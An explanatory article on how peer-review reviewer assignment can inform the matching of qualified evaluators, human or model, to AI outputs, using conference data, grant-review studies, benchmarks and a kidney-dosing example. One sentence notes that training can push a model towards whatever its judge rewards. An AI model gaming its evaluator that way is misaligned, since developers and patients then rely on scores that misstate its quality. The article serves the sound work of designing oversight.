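# Matching AI outputs to qualified evaluators: what reviewer assignment in peer review teaches

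## How peer review assigns reviewers and how AI outputs are judged

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Computer scientists publish mainly through conferences, and the organisers of a large one have a few weeks to match several thousand papers with several thousand reviewers. The resulting list of who reviews what is called an assignment. Software now produces it from the text of the papers, the reviewers' past work and stated preferences, and rules about workload and personal ties.

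Developers of AI models face a similar problem. Their models produce answers, computer programs, proofs and reports, and a person or another model has to judge at least some of these outputs before anyone can train on them, rank the models or rely on them. The review article *Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review* groups peer review with crowdsourcing, peer grading and hiring as "distributed human evaluations", in which a set of people judge a set of items, but each person sees only a few items and each item gets only a few evaluators. The verdict on an item therefore depends partly on who judges it, so choosing the evaluator is part of the judging. The word "human" fits the evaluation of AI outputs less and less well, since models now do much of it.

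### A conference from submission to decision

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence is one of the largest general conferences in its field. Its 2021 edition is unusually well documented because the people who ran the reviewer matching published a long account of it, *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022). Authors registered 9,071 abstracts and submitted full papers for 7,133 of them. Nearly 10,000 reviewers took part, and final decisions came roughly three months after submission.

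Authors uploaded papers and tagged each with one main subject keyword and any number of secondary ones. Reviewers also chose keywords and supplied a link to their publications. The organisers' software used this information to compute an affinity score between 0 and 1 for each plausible pair of reviewer and paper, estimating how well the reviewer's expertise fit the paper. The score combined the keyword match with two measures of similarity between the paper's text and the reviewer's earlier writing. Reviewers also bid on papers, marking them "not willing", "in a pinch", "willing" or "eager", and the bids raised or lowered the scores. This stage is easy to get wrong, and the organisers had to change the initial matching because they had miscalibrated the scoring function. Reviewers emailed complaints.

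The organisers then checked for conflicts of interest, which are ties, such as a shared employer or a recent joint paper, that give a reviewer a stake in the verdict. They found 2,674,372 conflicting pairs. Participants' declarations and the author lists of the submitted papers accounted for 96.4% of them. The rest came from a publication database, which revealed undeclared co-authors and was used to infer who had probably supervised whom. The database added at least one conflict to 78.8% of submissions.

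An optimisation program then picked the set of pairs with the highest total score. In the first phase, each reviewer could get at most three papers (the load limit) and each paper had to get two reviewers (the coverage). The program also allowed slightly lower scores to keep past co-authors off the same paper and to make collusion harder.

Reviewing ran in two phases. When both first-phase reviewers confidently recommended rejection, the paper went no further, and 2,615 papers (37%) ended there. The organisers used the reviews this saved for the remaining papers, which got at least four each. Their authors could respond to the reviews, reviewers discussed the responses, area chairs made recommendations and the program chairs decided. Leyton-Brown and colleagues estimated that a paper rejected in the first phase would have had a 2.9% chance of acceptance if it had continued. They based this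 on papers that had failed to get two confident reviews on time and so went through to the second phase whatever their scores. They drew pairs of reviews from these papers and compared them with the eventual decisions.

Program chairs once matched papers to reviewers themselves, and at small conferences they still can. *Comparative Analysis of Existing Methods and Algorithms for Automatic Assignment of Reviewers* (2010) limits manual assignment to conferences with few papers and with reviewers whom the chairs know well, because accuracy falls as numbers grow. By 2012 large conferences were receiving well over 1,000 submissions, and Charlin, Zemel and Boutilier (2012), in *A Framework for Optimizing Paper Matching*, judged the task too large for any single chair. They added that load limits and conflicts generally prevent chairs from dividing it satisfactorily, because a reviewer assigned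 by one chair is no longer free for another. AAAI 2021 had about 70 million possible pairs of paper and reviewer, which would take one chair more than two years of continuous work to check at one second each. Leyton-Brown and colleagues also cite the tight timetable and a surge of openly dishonest behaviour, and conclude that there is no alternative to automation. People still made about 4.5% of the final assignments by hand. Area chairs suggested many of these after reading the first-phase reviews and seeing which expertise was missing.

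The numbers have grown a good deal since. AAAI's 2026 conference drew more than 30,000 initial submissions and needed over 28,000 committee members. Its chairs later wrote on AAAI's blog that, at that size, a single small problem could have grown into something unmanageable. The organisers also added an AI reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system wrote a labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. These reviews carried no score and replaced no human reviewers. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review caught concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would likely have caught. AAAI's call for papers for 2027 again provides for one AI-generated review per paper, which will not be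 used in the decision.

### How developers judge AI outputs

Developers use judgments of AI outputs to adjust models during training, to compare models on fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks, and to monitor models already in use. They rely on the same few kinds of evaluator for all three purposes.

Crowd workers are people recruited in large numbers for short judging tasks, usually without a test of subject knowledge. Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena similarly rely on volunteers, who vote for the better of two answers. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, grant that such votes give a useful overall signal of what users like, but find the scores noisy, subjective and without expert grounding, which is a serious weakness for questions about tax law.

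Hired specialists are people a developer pays for their knowledge of the subject. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs, and recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. The workforce also includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

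OpenAI currently runs a large programme of this kind with a network of physicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians, across 60 countries and 26 specialties, have so far reviewed over 700,000 example responses. They check whether a response is accurate, clear and suitably cautious, and whether it should have sent the person to a doctor. In one comparison, physicians wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel rated the current model's answers higher. A medical licence therefore does not guarantee that an evaluator would have written a better answer than the model, though people can often judge work they could not have produced.

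A model judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs. Developers want model judges because expert grading is slow. In the benchmark GDPval, which consists of realistic tasks from many occupations, specialists from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour. *GDPval* (2025) reports that two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, while an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A later study, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), used no human graders for its main analysis. Instead, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compared each AI output with an expert's work, without being told which was which and with the order balanced. As a check, the study also tested agreement between three different models, which gave the same verdict between 72% and 77% of the time. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, because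 models that make the same mistakes would also agree.

Specialists and model judges often work together through a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert writes once and a model then applies to any number of outputs. For *PRBench*, 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, each criterion with a weight between −10 and 10. Akyürek and colleagues compared verdicts on 101 tasks using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts was 0.589. The best model judge averaged 0.605 with the experts, and the weakest averaged 0.535. The medical benchmark HealthBench has the same design, with 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria by the count in *ClinConsensus* (2026). When a rubric is used, matching matters most in choosing who writes the criteria.

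Automatic checks are programs that test an output without judgement, for instance by running code or comparing a number with the correct one. They seldom cover everything. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a benchmark in which AI agents work in simulated patient records. The benchmark combines checks on the state of the record with rubric grading of the reasoning and documentation, and a run succeeds only if it passes both.

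Monitoring relies most heavily on automation because of the volume of messages. OpenAI runs automatic monitors over ChatGPT's health conversations, which total billions of messages a week, and reports that the share of responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The reliability of that figure depends on how accurately the monitors flag problems.

### Where papers and AI outputs differ

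Conference papers arrive in one batch. For its 2027 meeting, AAAI (2026) set a single deadline of July 28 for full papers and scheduled final decisions for November 30, so its software can compare every paper with every reviewer before assigning any. Outputs from a model in use arrive continuously and unpredictably, so an evaluator who takes one may be busy when a better match arrives later. Benchmarks are an exception because their tasks are known beforehand, as with the 220 in GDPval's expert-graded set. Conference methods should therefore work for benchmarks with little change, but they would have to be adapted for monitoring models in use.

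Outputs are also far more numerous. Suppose a model produces a million a day and people review 0.1% of them:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 5 minutes = 5,000 minutes ≈ 83 hours a day

That is a full shift of reading every day for ten or eleven people, with one evaluator per output instead of the several reviewers that a conference requires. Five minutes per output is also optimistic. At GDPval's pace of an hour or more, the same sample would take over 1,000 hours. A million outputs a day is a low figure too. If one billion of the weekly health messages on ChatGPT are model outputs, a 0.1% sample is about 143,000 a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take roughly 1,500 people, compared with a network of some 260 physicians. The same problem is emerging in research. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each and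 another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. It finds that at every stage of research, AI can generate plausible work faster than it can show that the work is correct. The first decision in judging AI outputs is therefore which ones a person should review at all, a decision that conferences hardly face.

*Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review* explains that much of the cheating in peer review happens because authors' careers are at stake. No human author's career depends on a model's answer, which removes the most obvious motive for a deal between author and reviewer. Judgments can still be distorted, because companies have money at stake in the verdicts and training can push a model towards whatever its judge rewards. AI evaluation also loses a useful check, since an author who gets a careless review will object in detail and by the deadline, but nobody will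 do this for a misjudged output unless someone builds a substitute.

The last difference favours AI outputs, because some of them have a known correct answer and papers do not. In 2014, the organisers of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had two independent committees review the same 10% of submissions. The committees agreed on the strongest and weakest papers, but one accepted many borderline papers that the other rejected, and nobody could say which was right. By contrast, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) includes a kidney-function calculation with a known result of 35.33. One candidate output misstates the patient's weight by a third of a kilogram and gets 35.57, and a one-line formula measures the error. Known answers also help developers check evaluators. A developer can mix solved cases into an evaluator's queue and count the mistakes, which a program chair has no good way of doing.

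### A dose and the code that computes it

Most real outputs are only partly checkable. For example, a hospital doctor might ask a model how to dose an antibiotic for a 59-year-old woman who weighs 44 kg and has kidney failure. The model replies with a recommended dose, a short explanation and a Python function that computes the dose from the patient's data. This format is realistic. The prompts in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) instruct the model not to do arithmetic itself, but to write code and fill in the values from the patient's notes.

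Failing kidneys remove many drugs slowly, so a normal dose can build up to a toxic level. Doctors therefore estimate creatinine clearance, the rate at which the kidneys clear a waste product from the blood, often with the Cockcroft-Gault equation:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg × g ÷ (72 × serum creatinine in mg/dL)

where g is 1 for men and 0.85 for women. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) prints a model's worked answer for just such a patient, with a serum creatinine of 4.2 mg/dL. The result, 10.0 mL/min, is correct. On the way there the model gives her body-mass index as 18.7, when her height and weight make it 18.5, right at the usual border of underweight. That index decides which body weight belongs in the equation. Here the slip changed nothing, and an automatic check of the final number would have passed the output without a remark.

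The code can fail in ways that only some evaluators would notice. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) shows a model-drafted version of this calculation that adjusts the weight of overweight patients but leaves out the rules for normal and underweight ones. A programmer could read every line and find no bug, because the fault is a missing medical rule. A clinician, in turn, could miss a unit error. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and this patient's 4.2 mg/dL is 371 on that scale. A function that skips the conversion returns a clearance of 0.1 instead of 10. A clinician would know that 0.1 is wrong, but might never see it if the test patient's values were already in the right units.

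Even if the creatinine clearance is calculated correctly, the recommended dose may be wrong. *EHR-MCP* (2025), which tests models on hospital records, specifies the creatinine value closest to the date of treatment. An older value could miss a later decline in kidney function. Someone must also judge whether the equation suits this patient, and whether the recommended dose follows from the clearance for this drug and this infection. A kidney specialist or clinical pharmacist can do that, and a software engineer can check whether the function does what the explanation claims, but few people can do both.

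## What makes an evaluator qualified

Competence depends on the question as well as the person, so someone can be qualified to judge one part of an output and not another. In the antibiotic example, a kidney specialist can say whether the Cockcroft-Gault equation suits a 44 kg patient, but may be unable to say whether the Python function converts its units correctly. An evaluator is competent on a given question about an item if they would usually answer it correctly, working alone with the time and tools available.

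Two rates describe how qualified an evaluator is: the share of faulty outputs they reject and the share of sound outputs they accept. The first rate isn't enough alone, because someone who rejects everything catches every fault. How high each rate needs to be depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and missing an overdose is far more serious than asking for an unnecessary second look.

The definition works only where a right verdict exists. The patient's creatinine clearance is 10.0 mL/min whoever checks it. For a grant proposal, researchers have to use later results, such as citations, in place of a right verdict, and for a long report on an open research question, informed opinion may be the best standard available.

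### What organisers go by instead

Organisers seldom know an evaluator's two rates, so they rely on things that are easier to see. Of these, knowledge of the topic has the best support. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals that the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private research funder, received between 2012 and 2018. They estimated how well each reviewer knew a proposal's topic by comparing its title and summary with the reviewer's earlier publications, and followed the funded projects for at least five years. Scores predicted publications and citations when the reviewer knew the topic well, but not when the reviewer had average or little knowledge of it.

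Seniority and prestige are weaker signs of a good evaluator. In the same data, reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but their scores predicted results no better. *Predicting Experimental Results* compares experts' forecasts of 15 experimental treatments and finds that no measure of expertise predicted greater accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. This result should count for less here, because forecasting an experiment differs from finding a fault in a finished answer.

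Credentials are usually too broad to show who is qualified to judge a particular output. A dermatologist and a nephrologist may hold the same medical licence, but only the nephrologist regularly doses antibiotics for patients with failing kidneys. Confidence is also a poor guide unless it is checked. Franzoni and colleagues note from earlier research that experts often hold mistaken beliefs with high confidence.

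Evaluators can agree because they influence one another, so agreement is a less objective sign of competence than it looks. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and could revise their scores after seeing other people's. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Agreement also depends on what people are comparing, even when their competence stays the same. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts compared research reports by different AI systems. They agreed 55.3% of the time on two strong systems of similar quality and 73.1% of the time on a strong and a weak one.

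Measuring how often an evaluator finds errors comes closest to the definition, but it takes a lot of data. An evaluator who catches 16 of 20 planted faults has an observed rate of 80% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 94%). If they catch 80 of 100, the interval is still about 71% to 87%. That result also covers only one kind of output and one kind of fault.

### Measuring competence

The easiest way to find out who is qualified is to ask people. Conferences do this through bids, before anyone reads the papers. In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) point out that a bid mixes expertise with willingness to review, and that reviewers bid after only a brief look at the paper. Reviewers can rate their expertise more accurately after reading the whole paper, but conferences then get ratings only for the reviewer-paper pairs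 their software chose, and never learn about good reviewers who weren't assigned.

Stelmakh and colleagues collected expertise ratings that do not depend on any matching software. They asked 58 computer scientists about papers they had read in the past year for their own reasons, and the participants gave 477 ratings of their expertise, from 1 to 5 in quarter-point steps. But the participants were judging themselves, and someone who lacks the relevant knowledge may not realise what they are missing. The sample is also narrow, as about 40% of the participants worked or studied at one university.

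Other researchers hide one of a scientist's papers and check whether the software ranks that scientist among the best reviewers for it. Authors know their own papers, but software that can recognise a person's own work may still be bad at finding people who can judge someone else's. Researchers can also ask outside experts who would be competent to review a paper. One early dataset collected such opinions on 650 paper-reviewer pairs, but the experts may not have known everything the reviewers knew.

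The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026) used data from the European Southern Observatory, where applicants for telescope time review one another's proposals. It tested how well software identified proposals' authors and how well it matched reviewers' ratings of themselves as "expert", "intermediate" or "non-expert". Keyword matching beat the language model GPT-4o mini at identifying authors, but GPT-4o mini matched the self-ratings better.

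Items with known answers avoid these problems but have their own bias, because a developer can only plant faults that somebody already knows about. An evaluator might catch every wrong number and still miss a subtle omission, such as the missing rule for underweight patients in the dosing code. Evaluators may also recognise test items and take more care over them. A developer can reduce both problems by drawing test items from real failures that were discovered later, and by mixing in sound outputs so that evaluators can't score well by flagging everything.

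### The case for sending outputs to experts

"Experts give better verdicts, so route outputs to experts" sounds obvious, but it rests on several claims that could fail separately:

1. Some verdicts on the output are better than others, whoever gives them.
2. People who know more about the subject reach the better verdict more often.
3. Organisers can identify those people before assigning the output.
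4. Bias does not cancel out what the experts' knowledge adds.
5. Someone available knows enough to judge the whole output.

Franzoni and colleagues' results support the claim that knowledge helps, at least for research proposals. They also suggest that organisers can identify knowledgeable people from their publications, but crowd workers and many hired specialists have no publications. There is less evidence from AI outputs.

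### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues tested the model judge of ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for AI systems that search scientific literature and write long, cited reports. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives four scores. Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question, and answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims with full support.

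Five experts, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, took part in the study. In the near-expert setting, four computer scientists each picked five existing benchmark questions in or near their field. In the deep-expert setting, all five experts each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately. For every question, they read three reports, judged each on the four qualities and ranked them, which took about 90 minutes. This gave 60 pairs of reports in the near-expert setting and 75 in the deep-expert setting.

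The table shows how often the experts and the model judge gave the same verdict on a pair. It also gives Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two judges order items (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

| Quality | Agreement, near-experts | Agreement, deep experts | Tau, near-experts | Tau, deep experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
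| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Average of the four scores | 66.7% | 58.7% | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Hwang and colleagues write that deeper expertise narrowed the gap between human and model, but also that the model judge aligns better with near-experts. These statements refer to different measures. With deeper expertise, agreement rose by 11 points on relevance but fell by 8 points on the average of the four scores. Tau fell on every measure, including relevance.

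The samples are too small to put much weight on either change. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −6 to +28 points for the rise on relevance and from about −24 to +8 for the change in the average. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person read three reports and so contributed three pairs. The two settings also used different questions, and the deep-expert setting did not include Elicit, one of the AI systems. Experts had often disagreed with the model judge about Elicit's reports, so its absence should have raised agreement, which makes the fall in the average somewhat more convincing and the rise on relevance somewhat less so.

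A follow-up covered 151 disagreements about relevance, taken from the 20 questions where human and model scores differed most. The experts saw the disputed passage and, where available, the model's reasoning. They could keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. Both near-experts and deep experts kept their own answers only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the model's answer significantly more often than deep experts, who more often called the difference subjective.

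A near-expert who switched might have learned something from the model's explanation or been talked out of a correct judgement. The study had no answer key, so it cannot show which happened. The table has the same limit, because a deep expert will agree with the model less whether they notice a fault it misses or have unusual personal expectations. The study is therefore decent evidence that deeper knowledge changes verdicts, but not that it improves them. It also gives a reason to have evaluators record their own verdict before they see a model's, particularly when they are working at the edge of their field.

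The results also raise doubts about whether reports like these have a single best verdict. When two experts independently compared the same reports on randomly chosen questions, they agreed 55.0% of the time. The overall rankings of one expert, whom the paper calls FancyFox, most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while those of another expert, WoolyCat, gave much more weight to citation recall. Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing evaluators by the purpose of the evaluation. Deep experts should check detailed content, but near-experts may be better at predicting what ordinary users will think of a report. For the antibiotic dose, safety matters much more than users' opinions.

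### Bias for and against familiar work

Specialists may favour work that resembles their own, or treat it as competition. Grant review offers better evidence on this than AI evaluation does, but the two best-known studies have opposite results.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school. The team randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities, and reviewers worked alone. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's publications to measure how far the proposal was from the reviewer's own work.

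In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues that assigned reviewers to proposals at random, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. For the same proposal, after adjusting for each reviewer's general strictness, the most distant reviewers scored 0.86 points higher than the closest ones on a 10-point scale. Because the assignment was random, closeness must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more flaws. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests. For instance, reviewers were not especially harsh on proposals that were both close to their work and highly novel, which would be the most threatening competition. The experiment did not measure the proposals' true quality, so it cannot show that the stricter scores were more accurate.

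Expertise did not help with unfamiliar ideas either. Close and distant reviewers both gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, which combined keywords that had rarely or never appeared together before. These proposals may have been worse, but evaluators could similarly mark down an AI output that reaches a correct answer by an unusual route.

The larger study concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss applications in committee. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), a draft of the study, linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would confuse relatedness with quality. Li instead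 compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation would. Li could estimate quality even for rejected applications because scientists often apply with nearly finished research and publish it anyway. Related reviewers were biased towards related applicants but also better at recognising good applications. The draft estimates that removing their influence would have lowered the quality of funded research, measured by publications and citations, by 2% to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate"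 the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the published estimate of the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest that differences in procedure may explain the opposite results, since NIH reviewers know the applicants' names and reach decisions together. If so, specialists are strict about content they know well but generous to applicants they know. Evaluating AI outputs is usually closer to the anonymous setting, at least when evaluators do not know which company's model they are judging, so we should expect specialists to be strict. However, Franzoni and colleagues found that topic experts were generally accurate when they gave bad scores but made large errors when they gave very good ones. They could not establish why, and they did not assign reviewers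 at random.

Developers can still use specialists, but these findings affect how they should use the scores. Suppose a close specialist gives one output a 6 and someone in a distant field gives another a 6.5. In Boudreau and colleagues' data, the difference in the evaluators' distance from the topic could alone account for more than that half point. A developer who sends different outputs to different specialists should correct for each evaluator's strictness and closeness to the topic, or use pass-or-fail questions with precise criteria. Developers also have more reason to get a second opinion when a specialist praises an output enthusiastically than when a specialist criticizes it.

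### When nobody can judge the whole output

The clinical rules and the code in the antibiotic answer need different evaluators, so a better specialist may not help. For the same reason, a team should not consist of the most qualified people in one field. As an example with invented figures, suppose half of all faults are medical and half are in the code, and evaluators make mistakes independently. A clinician catches 90% of the medical faults and 20% of the code faults, while a programmer catches 10% of the medical faults and 90% of the code faults. Two clinicians would together catch 67.5% of all faults, while a clinician and a programmer would catch 91.5%.

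One clinician: 55% of faults caught

Two clinicians: 67.5%

One clinician and one programmer: 91.5%

The programmer's overall average is slightly lower than a second clinician's, 50% against 55%, but the programmer adds almost three times as much to the team. Assignment software that ranks people by their individual fit to the whole output would choose two clinicians.

Faults where the two fields meet, such as the skipped conversion from micromoles per litre, are harder. The best solution is to turn the problem into a question that either the programmer or the clinician can answer. The programmer can list every input with the unit the function requires, and describe in plain English what the function does for underweight, normal and overweight patients. A clinician reading that list could spot both the wrong unit and the missing weight rule. The programmer can also run the function with a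 creatinine value of 371, straight from the laboratory report, and show the clinician the resulting clearance of 0.1 mL/min, which the clinician can reject without knowing Python.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a more formal way to use partial competence. The method estimates how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. Each specialist covers one of the possible answers. For example, when the question is which disease a patient has, a cardiologist may rule out heart disease without knowing the correct diagnosis. Yin and colleagues call such a judgement a complementary label.

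For each question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" supplies the correct answer. A "no" rules out one option, and the organiser checks whether the AI system chose it. A system that is right never chooses the ruled-out option. A system that is wrong has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, where K is the number of options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The system therefore chooses the ruled-out option with this probability:

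(1 − accuracy) ÷ (K − 1)

Rearranging gives the estimate:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions on which the system chose the ruled-out option

Accuracy can be estimated without anyone knowing the correct answers. If evaluators rule out one wrong option on each of 300 four-option questions, and a system chooses the ruled-out option 20 times, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 20/300, or 80%.

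However, each "no" carries little information. To match the precision of a set of ordinary labels, the organiser needs 1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy times as many complementary ones, where K is the number of options. That is 3.5 times for four options and 80% accuracy, but 71 times for 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues also combine the two kinds of label, giving more weight to whichever produces the more precise estimate.

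Tests of the method used general, medical, scientific and mathematical benchmarks, mostly with the small model GPT-5-nano. On a set of medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy on the full set with known answers. The method did badly when the system had to sort 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Complementary labels gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%. In another test, software used the estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

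However, Yin and colleagues generated the labels by computer from the known answers, without any specialists, so the tests confirm the mathematics but do not show whether real cardiologists rule out options reliably. The method also assumes that each question has exactly one correct option, that specialists' fields do not overlap and that the organiser chooses among the specialists at random. A specialist who chose to rule out the most tempting wrong answer would bias the estimate. Yin and colleagues suggest ways to allow for mistaken or biased specialists, but did not test them here.

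The antibiotic answer does not fit these assumptions, because it can have a medical fault and a coding fault at once, and a programmer who finds no bug has learned nothing about whether the dose is right. The formula therefore cannot estimate how often such answers are right. The narrow question still applies. Each specialist reports only the faults they are competent to find, and the output passes only if competent evaluators have checked every part and none of them has found a serious fault.

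### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act does not define competence or specify how to measure it, but Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, such as understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust machines too much, disregard an output and stop the system.

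To provide oversight, an evaluator also needs the authority to act on their judgment, which peer review mostly takes for granted. A pharmacist who recognises a wrong dose but cannot stop it from reaching the ward is a competent evaluator but provides no oversight.

The duty applies to organisations that use high-risk systems in their work. It does not cover how a developer chooses people to grade training data or benchmark answers. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Dosing software that needs outside certification as a medical device would be high-risk, but a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because a doctor asks it about a dose.

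The original text applied the duty to listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a hospital needs to check which timetable is in force as well as which type of system it uses.

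## Text-similarity scores as estimates of expertise

Conference software computes affinity scores mainly from what reviewers have published, on the assumption that people who write about a subject can also judge others' work on it. The main methods all turn texts into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are, but they differ in how they produce the numbers.

### Counting words

TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", represents a text as a vector, a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. The number is high if the word occurs often in this text and rarely in others. Amado Olivo and colleagues use a common version of the formula:

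weight = count in this text × (ln((1 + N) ÷ (1 + n)) + 1)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Software then compares two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of each word's two weights. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors keeps a text from scoring higher merely for being long. The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

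As an example, take the antibiotic answer from earlier and three words from a collection of 999 texts. All the counts are invented.

| Word | Texts containing it | Rarity factor | Count in the answer | Count in a nephrologist's papers | Count in a programmer's manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 499 | 1.69 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| creatinine | 9 | 5.61 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Python | 9 | 5.61 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

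The nephrologist's similarity to the answer is 0.89 and the programmer's is 0.31. "Patient" is the nephrologist's most frequent word, but "creatinine" accounts for about nine-tenths of the match because it is much rarer.

The system that spread text scores through machine learning and computer vision used a slightly different calculation. Charlin and Zemel (2013), in *The Toronto Paper Matching System*, describe how they built it for the 2010 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS) and how nine other conferences took it up. The system joins a reviewer's past papers into one long document. It then calculates how probable the submission's words would be if someone drew them at random from that document, and adds up the logarithms:

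score = sum of log f(w) over every word w in the submission

f(w) = R/(R + μ) × share of w in the reviewer's text + μ/(R + μ) × share of w in all texts

Here R is the number of words in the reviewer's text, and μ sets how long that text must be to outweigh the general average. Without the general average, a single word the reviewer had never used would have a probability of zero, and its logarithm would make the whole score minus infinity.

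Every additional word lowers the sum, so short papers get higher scores than long ones. This is harmless when organisers rank reviewers for one paper, but not when they compare scores across papers. Charlin and Zemel found that dividing by the paper's length was an acceptable fix. AI outputs range from one sentence to a long report, so a developer using this method would need the correction even more.

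### Topics and embeddings

Word counts treat "renal" and "kidney" as unrelated. Topic models address this by grouping words that tend to occur in the same texts. The usual one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), describes each text as a mixture of a fixed number of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. Charlin and Zemel offered LDA as an alternative way to compute the Toronto score. Each topic's proportion in the reviewer's papers is multiplied by its proportion in the submission, and the products are added up. If the antibiotic answer is 70% kidney medicine and 30% programming, a nephrologist whose writing is 90% kidney medicine and 10% programming gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A programmer with the opposite mixture gets 0.34.

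Topic models with broad topics miss narrow differences in expertise. A researcher who studies dialysis machines and one who studies antibiotic doses may both have profiles that are 90% kidney medicine. In preliminary experiments on data from two NeurIPS conferences, Charlin and colleagues found that topic models performed worse than simpler methods.

Newer systems use embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes from a text. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, but texts on related subjects should get similar vectors even if they share few words. SPECTER, an embedding model for scientific papers, learns from citations which papers are related. *openreview-expertise*, the documentation of the scoring software on the conference platform OpenReview, describes training on groups of three papers, in which the first cites the second, and the second cites a third that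 the first doesn't cite. Training moves the first paper's vector towards the second's and away from the third's. SPECTER2 uses much the same design with more papers from more fields, and adds components for particular tasks, including one for finding similar papers. A related model, SciNCL, uses training examples selected by closeness in the whole citation network, because authors often fail to cite similar work.

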